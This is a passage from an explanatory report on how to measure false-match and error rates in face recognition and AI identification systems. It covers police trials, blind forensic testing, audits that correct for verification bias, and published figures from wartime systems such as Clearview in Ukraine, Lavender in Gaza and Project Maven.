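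This rate is far below the upper bounds from the volunteers, but much of the difference may be because 405 people are too few to demonstrate so low a rate. Police on the street also have the unusual advantage of being able to stop the person and ask who they are.

The police do not confirm every alert, and the record lists about 50 further alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of these were false, 2.3% of alerts would be wrong and the false-match rate would be about one in 70,000 faces. Decoys could help show whether they were false. A watchlist with as many well-matched prisoners as wanted people should have produced about 17 decoy alerts over the same period if the confirmed errors were the only ones, and about 66 if the unconfirmed alerts were false too. Chance alone would rarely hide a difference that large.

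The record does not include misses, so nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without an alert. The 79% from the volunteers is still the best guide.

BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces in an earlier year, ending in September 2025. Eight of the ten involved Black people. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the faces were Black people's. If the share was 40%, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance only about 1% of the time.

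A system can also have a low false-match rate per face and still produce poor results overall. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that railway police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces with one false match, but made no arrests as a direct result of the technology.

### Hidden tests in a forensic laboratory

The British tests left out the officers who check the alerts. To include human decisions, testers have to hide their items among real cases, a practice known as *blind proficiency testing*. The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas, which examines evidence for the city's police, has one of the largest programmes. Its quality staff invent cases and submit made-up evidence with known answers as ordinary casework. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2020) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*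 that the staff submitted 973 samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 of them as tests.

*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers about two and a half years of the fingerprint tests, with 376 prints in 144 invented cases. The examiners made no false identifications, but other errors occurred. When the right person was in the fingerprint database, the search put them on the candidate list only 41.7% of the time. Ordinary casework could not have revealed this, because a search that misses the right person looks the same as a search for someone who isn't on file.

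In *Blind Testing in Firearms* (2022), Neuman, Hundl and colleagues report that the firearms section also made no wrong conclusions, out of 570 from 51 cases. But where the items had a definite answer, examiners called 40.3% of comparisons inconclusive.

Hidden tests are a slow way to measure rare errors. Even if all 376 fingerprints could have led to a false identification, finding no errors would give an upper bound of 0.8% on the error rate. Examiners with the 0.17% error rate in the FBI's fingerprint study would make no mistakes on such a test more than half the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 planted prints, which would take 20 years at Houston's pace. The programme is much better at finding common failures, such as missed matches, lost samples and mislabelled items.

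### Tests that staff recognise

If staff recognise a planted case, they may treat it more carefully than a real one. Suppose that reviewers accept 20% of the false candidates from the software, but recognise 30% of the planted ones and reject them all. The measured acceptance rate would then be 14%. If they recognised only about 6%, as in Houston, it would be nearly 19%, which is close enough to the true rate for most purposes. But the Houston analysts may have suspected other cases without mentioning it.

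In a morgue, a planted test case would be easy to spot if the photograph came from another country, if no police officer remembered bringing in the body, or if the file listed no family to call. Testers can ask staff to report any suspicions before they see the results, and count the suspected cases separately. Staff must still handle those cases normally, because they will sometimes be wrong, and dismissing a real body as a test could leave a family without an answer.

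Staff who know that hidden tests exist may also become more careful with every case. The measured false-match rate would then be a poor estimate of the rate before testing began, but it would still be accurate for current work as long as the tests continue.

### Keeping tests out of live operations

A planted case can do harm if the system acts on it. A volunteer on a live watchlist would draw officers away while a wanted person walked past. In a morgue, a planted photograph could match a missing man, and someone might call his family.

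Tests of the software alone can avoid most of this risk. A morgue can copy its gallery, add the decoys to the copy, and search it with the same images at the same threshold. The software gives the same scores there as in the live system, and no family sees the results. Only tests of people need planted items in the live queue. For those, someone outside the team should hold the list of planted cases and stop any match to one before it leaves the building. Tests of a system that selects military targets should use only recordings, because a planted case that slipped past this safeguard could get somebody killed.

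Decoys are hardest to use in a portal like FaceTagr, where relatives choose from photographs of the dead. The decoys would have to be photographs of bodies identified elsewhere, and testers could learn how often relatives accept a wrong body only by deliberately showing them one. No measurement justifies doing that to a grieving family. Testers could instead pay volunteers to search for a stranger using a set of family photographs, but volunteers have not spent weeks hoping to find someone and may be quicker to reject a poor likeness.

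## Audits that check a sample of matches afterwards

An audit measures errors on real cases, rather than on planted probes and decoys that testers have arranged. Staff take some of the matches a system has already made, establish the right answers with a reference method such as DNA, and count the false matches. Audits are a good way to measure rare errors because the search has already gathered most of the likely ones among its hits. Only about 65 of the 650,000 pairs in the invented morgue are false matches, so 40 pairs drawn at random would almost certainly include none, while 40 drawn from the 140 hits would include about 17.

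The result depends on which 40 hits the laboratory tests. Suppose relatives recognised 60 of the 140 bodies, and the laboratory tests 40 of those because the families are waiting. It might find two errors and report that 5% of the system's matches are false, with a 95% interval of 1% to 17%. If it tested 40 of the 140 at random, it would find about 17 errors, or 43%, with an interval of roughly 27% to 59%. Only the second interval contains the true rate. Testing all 60 recognised bodies would narrow the first interval without removing the bias.

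This is the same verification bias that comes from testing only disputed bodies, but here it makes the system look better. Medical researchers often overlook it. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals, and another found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 studies.

### Correcting for who was checked

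Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, which de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Staff sort the cases by whatever decided who was tested, find the error rate among the tested cases in each group, and assume that the untested cases in that group have the same rate. Suppose the laboratory also tests 20 of the 80 hits that relatives did not recognise:

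| Relatives' opinion | Hits | Tested | Wrong among those tested | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 60 | 40 | 2 (5%) | 3 |
| Not recognised | 80 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 56 |
| All hits | 140 | 60 | 16 (27%) | 59 (42%) |

The uncorrected rate is 27%, and the corrected rate is 42%, close to the true 43%. The correction can also be large in practice. In a study of needle tests for breast cancer, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, it lowered the estimated share of cancers that the test detected from 97% to 86%.

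The method needs some tested cases in every group. If the laboratory had tested only recognised bodies, any number of the other 80 hits could be false, so the share of false hits could be anywhere from 2% to 59%.

The method also requires staff to know why cases were chosen for testing. Suppose that police chose the 20 unrecognised bodies because the clothing looked wrong, and did not write that down. They might find 19 errors instead of 14, and the "corrected" rate would be 56%. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this mistake from the data, because the reason was never recorded. If staff record several reasons, they can use an extended version of the method, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies to three screening tests at once.

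### Drawing the sample

If auditors choose cases at random, they do not have to guess why some were checked and others were not. Cases can have different chances of being chosen, as long as the auditors know each chance. False matches are usually most common just above the threshold, so it makes sense to divide the cases into score bands and sample more heavily from the lowest bands.

When auditors test one case in five from a band, each tested case represents five, so they multiply the errors they find by five. This number is the case's weight. In the invented morgue, an audit of 121 bodies might look like this:

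| Score band | Bodies | Tested | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, well above the threshold | 70 | 14 | 5 | 1 false match | 5 |
| Hit, just above the threshold | 70 | 35 | 2 | 28 false matches | 56 |
| No hit, best score just below the threshold | 160 | 32 | 5 | 3 missed matches | 15 |
| No hit, lower scores | 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 0 missed matches | 0 |

The estimate is 61 false hits out of 140, or 44%. Without the weights, it would be 29 out of 49, or 59%, because the audit tested a larger share of the doubtful hits. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 14 for 49 hits drawn without bands.

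An audit of hits alone gives the false share of hits, but not the FPIR, because nobody knows how many of the 1,300 bodies have an entry in the gallery. Testing bodies that had no hit is expensive, but it makes it possible to estimate that number. By the audit's estimate, 79 hits are right and 15 bodies were missed, so about 94 have an entry and 1,206 do not. The FPIR is then 61 / 1,206, or 5%, which for a gallery of 500 means an FMR of about one in 10,000.

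The estimate of misses is much less certain. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no misses among 40 low-scoring bodies is compatible with 75 misses among the 1,000. The system may therefore have found 84% of the people it should have, or only 47%. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a similar weakness in the medical corrections when a test misses few cases.

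Auditors can check a hit by comparing the body's DNA with one family's, but to check a body without a hit, they have to compare its DNA with samples from the family of every person in the gallery. If only half of those families have given samples, about half the misses will go undetected.

Some sampled bodies will not yield a DNA profile. Replacing them with better-preserved ones brings back the bias the draw was meant to remove. If eight of 40 sampled bodies yield no profile and 13 of the other 32 matches are wrong, the auditors should report that between 13 and 21 of the 40 matches are wrong, or 33% to 53%.

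### Keeping the evidence for late answers

An audit can still work when the correct identities take years to establish, if staff draw the sample early and keep the records. They need to keep the search image, the candidate list and its scores, the software version and threshold, the relatives' choice, and one number that links all of this to the body.

Nepal has done part of this by numbering its graves. ABC News reported that soldiers guarded 281 bodies and body parts at the Gokarna forest site outside Kathmandu, and could later dig up and document the ones that DNA had identified. DNA testing of remains from the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center was still going on 18 years later. By then, investigators had matched 14,696 fragments to 1,637 of the 2,749 victims, according to *Disaster victim identification operations with fragmented, burnt, or commingled remains* (de Boer, Roberts and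 colleagues, 2020).

Bodies that families have already taken home are harder to audit. *Forensic odontology in DVI* warns that early burial or cremation after visual identification can leave errors that nobody can check. Pariyar reports that Nepal's rules require officials to keep photographs, fingerprints and DNA samples from bodies that remain unidentified. An audit needs the same from bodies that relatives have recognised. A tissue sample taken before release would let a laboratory check the match later without exhuming the body.

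If such a check finds an error, someone has to tell two families, and the auditors should agree in advance who will do it.

### Adding machine predictions

DNA tests are slow, but a computer can predict whether each match is correct. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a few checked cases with many of these predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and showed that it needs no assumption about how accurate the predictions are.

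Suppose that a large operation has 10,000 hits and a laboratory checks 200 of them at random. A second program also predicts whether each hit is false, perhaps from height, age and clothing. Write *Y* = 1 if a checked hit is really false and 0 if it is correct, and *f* = 1 or 0 for the program's prediction. Then

estimated false share = average of f over the unchecked hits + average of (Y − f) over the checked hits

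The second term corrects the program's bias. Suppose the program labels 39% of the 9,800 unchecked hits false. Among the 200 checked hits, it labels 80 (40%) false, but DNA shows that 86 (43%) are false. The program's rate is therefore 3 points too low, and the estimate is 39% + 3% = 42%.

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of f / N + variance of (f − Y) / n)

where *N* is the number of unchecked hits and *n* the number of checked ones. With thousands of unchecked hits, the first fraction is tiny, so the width depends mainly on how often the program and the DNA disagree. If they disagree on 20 of the 200, the margin is 4.5 points. The 200 checks alone would give a margin of 6.9 points, and reducing that to 4.5 would take about 470 checks.

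A poor program can make the interval wider, because the second term adds its mistakes to the uncertainty. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) solve this in *PPI++* by multiplying every prediction by a weight, λ:

estimated false share = λ × average of f over the unchecked hits + average of (Y − λf) over the checked hits

With λ = 1, this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the program. The analyst chooses λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible. In the example, the margins would be:

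| Second program | Original method | With a tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Right about 90% of the time | ±4.5 points | ±4.2 points |
| Right about 75% of the time | ±7.0 points | ±6.0 points |
| Tosses a coin | ±9.8 points | ±6.9 points |

A useless program therefore wastes only the effort of running it, and a mediocre one helps a little. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same weighted estimate where human judgements are the expensive part.

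This is a major advantage over the latent-class method, which underestimates the false-match rate when the two programs share mistakes. If the second program here is another face matcher that wrongly matches the same lookalikes, its predictions will be poor and the interval wider, but the estimate will not be biased.

The checked hits must still be a random sample. If the laboratory checks only bodies that relatives recognised, the correction describes the program's mistakes on those bodies and may be wrong for the rest. The program also must not have learned from the checked cases. The intervals above rely on approximations that need a fair number of errors. For example, if 200 checks found no errors and the program predicted none, the margin would be zero.

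### What counts as the right answer

The *Disaster Victim Identification Guide* (2023) from INTERPOL, the international police organisation, sets the standard rules for identifying disaster victims. It names fingerprints, teeth and DNA as the primary identifiers. Unique serial numbers on medical implants can also be reliable. Clothing, scars and personal descriptions are secondary identifiers, which usually support a primary one but are sometimes enough by themselves. Staff audit each file before a board led by a coroner or similar official decides the case.

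The guide warns that photographs can be "notoriously unreliable" and should not be the only evidence. It also says recognition by a witness is not enough after a large disaster, because bodies may be disfigured and relatives are under great stress. Under these rules, a face recognition match is a lead to follow up. That may change, since INTERPOL's 2024 conference on victim identification included a working group on "friction ridge and facial recognition."

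The best reference method depends on what records exist, because fingerprints and teeth must be compared with records from when the person was alive. After the 2002 Bali bombing, which killed 202 people, dental evidence identified more than 60% of the victims within three weeks, according to *Forensic dental and medical response to the Bali bombing* (Lain, Griffiths and Hilton, 2003). After Nepal's 2015 earthquake, dental evidence identified only six victims because reliable records were lacking, according to *A dental perspective on the successes and limitations*. Belongings, fingerprints and sometimes DNA identified 365.

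Dental findings also come in grades. INTERPOL's *Methods of Identification* (2023) lists "identification", "identification probable", "identification possible", "identity excluded" and "insufficient evidence". An auditor who counts "possible" as a confirmed match will underestimate the share of false matches, so the audit should report the middle grades separately, like inconclusive results in a black-box study.

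DNA is the only primary method that can work from relatives, so it is the natural choice in Nepal. However, a comparison with the parents can show that a dead man is their son, but not which son. If two brothers are missing and the face recognition software confuses them, the DNA test will confirm the false match. Some families in Nepal lost several members at once. When the remains of eight-year-old Sultan Tamang were returned to his family in December, his mother and four other relatives were still missing, according to The New Indian Express' *Grieving Nepal families receive first flood victims after DNA tests* (2026). In such cases, the laboratory needs DNA from the missing person's own belongings, or other evidence such as age or dental work.

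### When relatives recognise the wrong body

In Bali, families had identified 18 victims by sight before the formal process began. Lain and colleagues report that nine of these identifications were wrong. Many of the bodies were badly burned. With only 18 cases, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 26% to 74%. Griffiths, who sat on the identification board, estimated from his international experience that the error rate is one in three or more.

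Reported error rates are higher for the wars in the former Yugoslavia, where investigators often relied on clothing that families recognised. In *The Accuracy of Ante-Mortem Data and Presumptive Identification*, Simmons and Skinner (2006) report that DNA comparison later proved 30% to 38% of such identifications wrong. They do not explain how those cases were chosen for comparison, so verification bias may affect this figure too.

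Such errors also affect other cases. The International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP, 2019) reported that investigators in Kosovo had identified about 2,000 people in this way by 2001. ICMP (2017) reported that up to 400 unidentified sets of remains in the Pristina mortuary may result from mistakes made in 1999 and 2000. A family that has buried a stranger stops searching and may never give a DNA sample, so their relative's body remains unmatched. An audit that compares bodies only with families who are still searching will not find these errors.

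A second body at the hospital in Pokhara, Nepal, had two claimants, like Body No 1003. By then, families had taken 16 bodies home and police had sampled relatives in five disputed or doubtful claims. At least two of these roughly 20 claims, or about 10%, must have been wrong. The true rate could be much higher, because most undisputed claims went unchecked.

A relative's confidence does not show that a match is correct. In Onlinekhabar's *Families wait for DNA results to bring flood victims home*, a father in Chitwan says the lips in a photograph are exactly his son's. He may well have been right, and in ordinary practice relatives usually are. *Application of the “bubbling” procedure to dead body portraits in forensic identification* describes visual identification before routine autopsies as generally reliable, but notes reports of 50% errors elsewhere. Identifying a single body in a hospital,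 with a likely name already attached, is much easier than recognizing someone in a wall of hundreds of photographs.

### The effect of a faulty reference

Mistakes in the reference method change the measured rate in a predictable way. Let *q* be the true false share of hits, *c* the chance that the reference confirms a false match, and *r* the chance that it rejects a correct one. Then

measured false share = q × (1 − c) + (1 − q) × r

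The table compares a laboratory that gets 1% of cases wrong in both directions with relatives who accept half of the false matches and reject 5% of the correct ones:

| True false share | Measured with the laboratory | Measured with relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 43% | 24% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.2% |

Relatives make a bad system look much better than it is and a good one look worse. The laboratory is accurate enough to audit a system that is wrong half the time, but when it audits a very good system, most of the measured errors are the laboratory's own.

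If *c* and *r* are known, auditors can solve the equation for *q*, but this works poorly when errors are rare. A measured rate of 1.5% gives a true rate of 0.5% if the laboratory is wrong 1% of the time, but 1% if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. ICMP puts the certainty of its DNA matching at 99.95%. If that figure describes only the genetic comparison, it does not cover swapped samples or mislabelled bags.

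After a tiring stretch in Bali, two dentists tried about five comparisons before they noticed that they were matching records of missing people with other records of missing people. De Boer and colleagues report that remains from the 2014 Malaysia Airlines crash in Ukraine were re-examined repeatedly because they had become mixed and contaminated. Auditors can estimate a laboratory's error rate by sending it two samples from the same body under different numbers and counting how often the answers disagree, though this will miss any mistake that affects both samples.

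Mixing reference methods causes another bias. If DNA checks 70 of the morgue's hits and relatives check the other 70, and the relatives accept every correct match and half of the false ones, the measured false-match rate is 45 out of 140, or 32%. In a medical example, doctors X-rayed patients whose elbow test suggested a fracture but mostly telephoned the rest a week or so later. De Groot and colleagues used the X-rays that 181 of the other patients had received anyway, and found that a normal test result ruled out fractures less reliably than the published figure implied and fell short of the 97% target. They recommend reporting results for each reference method separately.

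The people who run the reference method should not know what the software proposed. After the 2015 earthquake, bodies reached one Nepali hospital already labelled with a likely name, which may have influenced the specialists who examined them. In an audit, each body should arrive labelled only with a number, and the laboratory should compare it with several families, including the one the software picked.

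## Reports from systems used in war

Nobody outside an army can draw a random sample of its matches and send them to a laboratory, so the public figures on AI identification in war come from companies, ministries, anonymous officers and outside investigators. Most are counts of searches, names or deaths, and only one, from Israel, resembles an audit.

### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Clearview AI, a New York company, searches for faces in billions of pictures that it has copied from the internet. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence began using the software in March 2022. According to The Star's *Ukraine says using AI facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers* (2022), the country's vice prime minister told Reuters that the aim was to identify the bodies of Russian soldiers and trace their families. Several figures have followed:

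| Date | Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Over 8,600 | The Washington Post | Searches on dead or captured Russians |
| April 2022 | 582 | IT Army, a volunteer hacking force | Bodies identified and families told |
| May 2022 | About 300 | Ministry of Digital Transformation | "Cases" identified |
| November 2023 | At least 350,000 | Clearview | Searches of every kind |
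| November 2023 | Over 230,000 | Ukrainian officials | Russian soldiers and officials identified |
| November 2023 | Over 71,000 | Ministry of Internal Affairs website | Russians named on a site for families of the dead |

Stars and Stripes (2022) carried the Post's report. Slashdot's *How Ukraine Uses Facial Recognition Technology to Identify Dead Russian Soldiers* quotes the minister, and Bergengruen's *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* gives the figures for 2023.

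None of these figures is a count of errors, and dividing one by another gives no useful rate. The 582 families are about 7% of the 8,600 searches, but the two numbers may not concern the same software. The Week's *Ukraine uses facial recognition to send photos of dead Russian soldiers* reports that the IT Army announced its figure in a Telegram video. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said in The Record's *At war with facial recognition* that the company had not given the IT Army access. The 230,000 identifications from 350,000 searches don't amount to a hit rate of 66%, because officials also search for people at checkpoints, collaborators and missing children, and may search for the same soldier many times.

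The figures have become less accurate as they have been repeated. IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022) misreported 8,600 searches as the faces of more than 8,600 dead soldiers.

Clearview puts its accuracy at 99.85%, but Bergengruen doesn't give the test, threshold or type of error behind this number. The type of error matters a great deal because the gallery is so large, with 40 billion pictures by November 2023. The best algorithm in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots worked at an FMR equivalent to about one in four billion. At that rate, a search of 40 billion pictures for a man who is in none of them would produce ten false matches on average. These might show only two or three different people, since someone with one picture online often has several, and multiplying the FMR by the gallery size doesn't work for software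 that adjusts its scores to the size of the gallery. Even so, an excellent algorithm could return a stranger nearly every time the man is not in the gallery.

The early testimonials are weaker evidence because a search of this size might seem to return exact hits even if many of them were wrong. Leonid Tymchenko, a deputy interior minister, tried the software on pictures of advancing Russian soldiers, and every photograph seemed to bring back an exact hit.

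Tymchenko had more information than a face, because a hit led to a profile with a name and a hometown. About two billion of the pictures came from VKontakte, a Russian social network. If false matches were spread evenly across the collection, an officer who kept only VKontakte profiles would discard about 95% of the false matches. The actual share would be lower, because false matches are more common between people from the same region.

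Ton-That told The Record that Clearview teaches users to look for further evidence, such as a tattoo that also appears in the online pictures. But the published totals do not separate identifications backed by such evidence from those based on the face alone.

Clearview's founder also told Ukraine that the software works on damaged faces, according to NDTV, which also reports that research for the US Department of Energy found face recognition less effective on decomposed faces. In The Moscow Times' *Amid Official Silence, Russian Soldiers' Families Get Answers From the Enemy* (2025), an expert named Ashbridge warns that decomposition could lead to a "significant percentage of wrong identifications". This is a prediction, not a measurement. The Australian mortuary tests suggest that damage to the faces would mostly make the software miss true matches, which would still leave a larger share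 of its hits false.

Some mothers who were sent a picture of a corpse wrongly identified as their son must have learned of the mistake when he phoned home. Nobody seems to have published a count of such cases, and Russian families have little reason to report them to Ukraine.

Ukraine has some of the records that an audit would need. Ton-That said that users must enter a case number and a crime type before each search, and that an administrator in each agency can review the searches. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine adopts unified rules for identifying dead civilians and soldiers*, reports that the country has also begun to standardise its reference evidence, with all regional teams now to follow the same rules for examining bodies, taking biological samples and keeping documents. If the case numbers can be traced to particular bodies, auditors could test a random sample of past searches. For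 Russian soldiers, they would still need DNA from relatives in Russia.

### INTERPOL's 126 suspects

In June 2026, 28 officers and experts from 11 countries met in Tunis and extracted 108,076 facial images from material that jihadist groups had published. INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) explains that AI tools removed duplicates and poor-quality images, leaving 6,362 for face recognition. Iraqi officers added hundreds more. By September, the operation had identified 126 people as foreign terrorist fighters.

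The 126 counts people, so 6,362 is a better denominator than 108,076, which counts pictures, many of them repeats. At an FPIR of 2%, 6,362 searches would produce about 127 false hits even if nobody in the pictures was on file. The number of identifications is therefore uninformative without the FPIR, which INTERPOL does not give.

Human review makes the worst case less likely. If the officers accepted 21% of false matches, as Edakoth's volunteers did on the hardest pairs, the software would need an FPIR of about 9% to leave 126 false identifications. But if the search had no threshold, the officers would have to accept a false match in only one search in 50. INTERPOL also says that thousands of images are still waiting, so the 126 may have come from fewer than 6,362 searches.

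INTERPOL's reported confirmation comes from this review, in which trained officers and analysts judge the same resemblance as the software. INTERPOL treats the matches as leads. Some already support court proceedings, including a case against two men in detention, and a trial could supply the independent evidence that the announcement lacks. But a false-match rate based only on cases that reach court would suffer from verification bias.

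### Checkpoints in Gaza

Frenkel (2024), reporting for The New York Times, described an Israeli face recognition programme in Gaza that began as a search for hostages and grew into a search for militants. Israeli intelligence officers told Frenkel that the programme had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted members of Hamas. They did not say how many people were scanned, how many were wrongly flagged or how many names were on the watchlist, so the false-match rate cannot be calculated from the report.

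The programme used software from the Israeli company Corsight, and officers complained that it struggled with grainy footage and hidden faces. Britain's National Physical Laboratory has since tested a Corsight product on streets in London and Cardiff. With a watchlist of 18,000, it gave a false alert for about one person in 5,700. At that rate, 100,000 people fleeing south through a checkpoint would have triggered about 18 false alerts. The British test took place in bright sunshine, so the rate in Gaza could easily be much higher.

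One of Frenkel's cases may not be a false match. Soldiers at a checkpoint picked out the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha by name, held him for two days and let him go. The software seems to have recognised him correctly, and the mistake was that his name was on the list of wanted people. This case would count as a success in an audit of whether the software matched faces to the right identities, but as a failure if the audit measured whether the people it picked out were militants.

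The Israeli military told The New York Times that it makes great efforts to limit harm to uninvolved people and could not discuss its operational capabilities. Corsight declined to comment.

### Lavender and its 90%

Lavender is an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. +972 Magazine (2024), citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had at one stage marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of its lists.

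By the officers' account, the checkers drew their sample at random, which makes this a better test than anything published about Clearview. They measured the share of listed people who were correctly listed, so about 10% of hits were false. The false match rate is the share of non-militants who were wrongly listed. With 3,700 wrong names among about 2.1 million non-militants in Gaza, that rate is under 0.2%, and a vendor could describe the same system as 99.8% accurate.

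If the staff checked a sample of 300 names and found 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the false share would be about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 of the 37,000 names.

A larger problem is that the staff checked the machine's choices against intelligence files, and the machine had also used intelligence to make those choices. According to +972, the people it wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a militant's former phone. A checker who saw the same name or phone might well agree with the machine. If the staff accepted half of the wrong names, a measured error of 10% would mean a true error of 20%.

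The 90% figure also applies only to one threshold and one definition of a militant. The officers said that the number of marked people kept changing as commanders moved the threshold, and a lower threshold would normally add names with weaker evidence. The check also didn't cover the strikes, so a bomb that killed a correctly listed man along with his neighbours would leave the 90% unchanged.

After the approval, human review was brief. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes one intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like "a stamp of approval". A reviewer has little chance in that time to catch an error that the original check missed.

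The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It did not publish a competing error rate. Two years later, Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, was still citing the 37,000 names and the 20 seconds. It added that no country other than the United States has officially admitted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

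### Project Maven

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses computer vision to find vehicles, buildings and people in drone and satellite images. Google worked on it at first and left in 2018 after its staff protested. Palantir, a US software company, supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines the results for commanders.

Manson (2024) reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Manson did not report how many images each was tested on, who determined the right answers, or whether both had the same time limit.

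More importantly, these seem to be hit rates, which leave out false alarms. Suppose a day's drone footage shows 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are tanks, and the software mistakes 1% of the others for tanks. At a hit rate of 60%, it finds 30 tanks and raises about 100 false alarms, so 77% of its detections are wrong. If the hit rate falls to 30% in snow, it finds 15 tanks, and 87% of its detections are wrong even if the snow causes no extra false alarms.

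Airwars reported in March 2026 that foliage and decoys also hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can drop below 30% in deserts like western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Manson's later book on the programme, *Project Maven*, puts the first models' accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). These figures describe early software. Current versions may be far better, but nobody has published comparable figures for them.

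Officials have published figures on speed but not on error rates. Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Maven, said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and that a team of 20 at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Without an error rate, those 1,000 decisions could include one bad target or a hundred.

In response to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, Palantir called Maven's "superior technology" critical to protecting civilians in war but gave no figures to support the claim.

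### Which strikes used AI?

To find the error rate of strikes that used AI, an investigator first has to know which strikes used it. The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, shows how hard that is. In February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said machine learning had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi.

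When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The agency that runs Maven puts a standard label on intelligence products made with AI, but that information apparently does not reach the record of the strike. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's reviews of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

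Al-Rawi's case might not involve a false match. The strike hit a parked car, and he was standing a few metres away. If the car was the intended target and a legitimate one, the software made no error.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts an example of the opposite problem from Manson's book. During the 2019 raid in Syria against the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat lost his right arm, and his two friends died. Barakat said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the fatal judgement was that the vehicle was a threat, which a test of object detection would not cover.

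The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has become part of the argument in Washington over AI targeting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) mentions the strike in its coverage of a September hearing, where witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Airwars had reported in March that Central Command was using several AI tools, including the Maven Smart System, to suggest targets in Iran in real time. That report establishes that AI was part of the campaign, but not that software proposed the school, misread an image of it or influenced the decision to fire.

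A school can be hit without a false match. Analysts can select a building from an out-of-date file, a missile can miss, or a commander can accept the risk to a school beside a real target. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which tool, if any, put the target on the list, what images the tool used, and who approved the target. If Central Command kept records of its strikes in Iran as it did for the strikes of 2024, it may be unable to answer these questions.

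### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi tried to get round this secrecy by comparing two periods. Maven arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson, and Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified. Bot Mutiny gives the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
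| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | Over 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this cautious conclusion, but not the stronger claim that Maven made strikes less accurate.

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest came from an increase to 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). These numbers are small, and a gap of this size would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

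Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This relaxed a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The new rules began during the "before" period, so it includes strikes under both the strict and the looser rules.

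But Maven could itself have caused the larger number of strikes, since the programme is meant to find more targets faster. If a system doubles the number of targets at the same false-match rate, it also doubles the number of wrong ones.

Civilian harm is therefore a poor measure of match errors, and the two can come apart in both directions:

| | Civilian harm reported | No civilian harm reported |
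|---|---|---|
| Right target | The strike also killed bystanders | The intended result |
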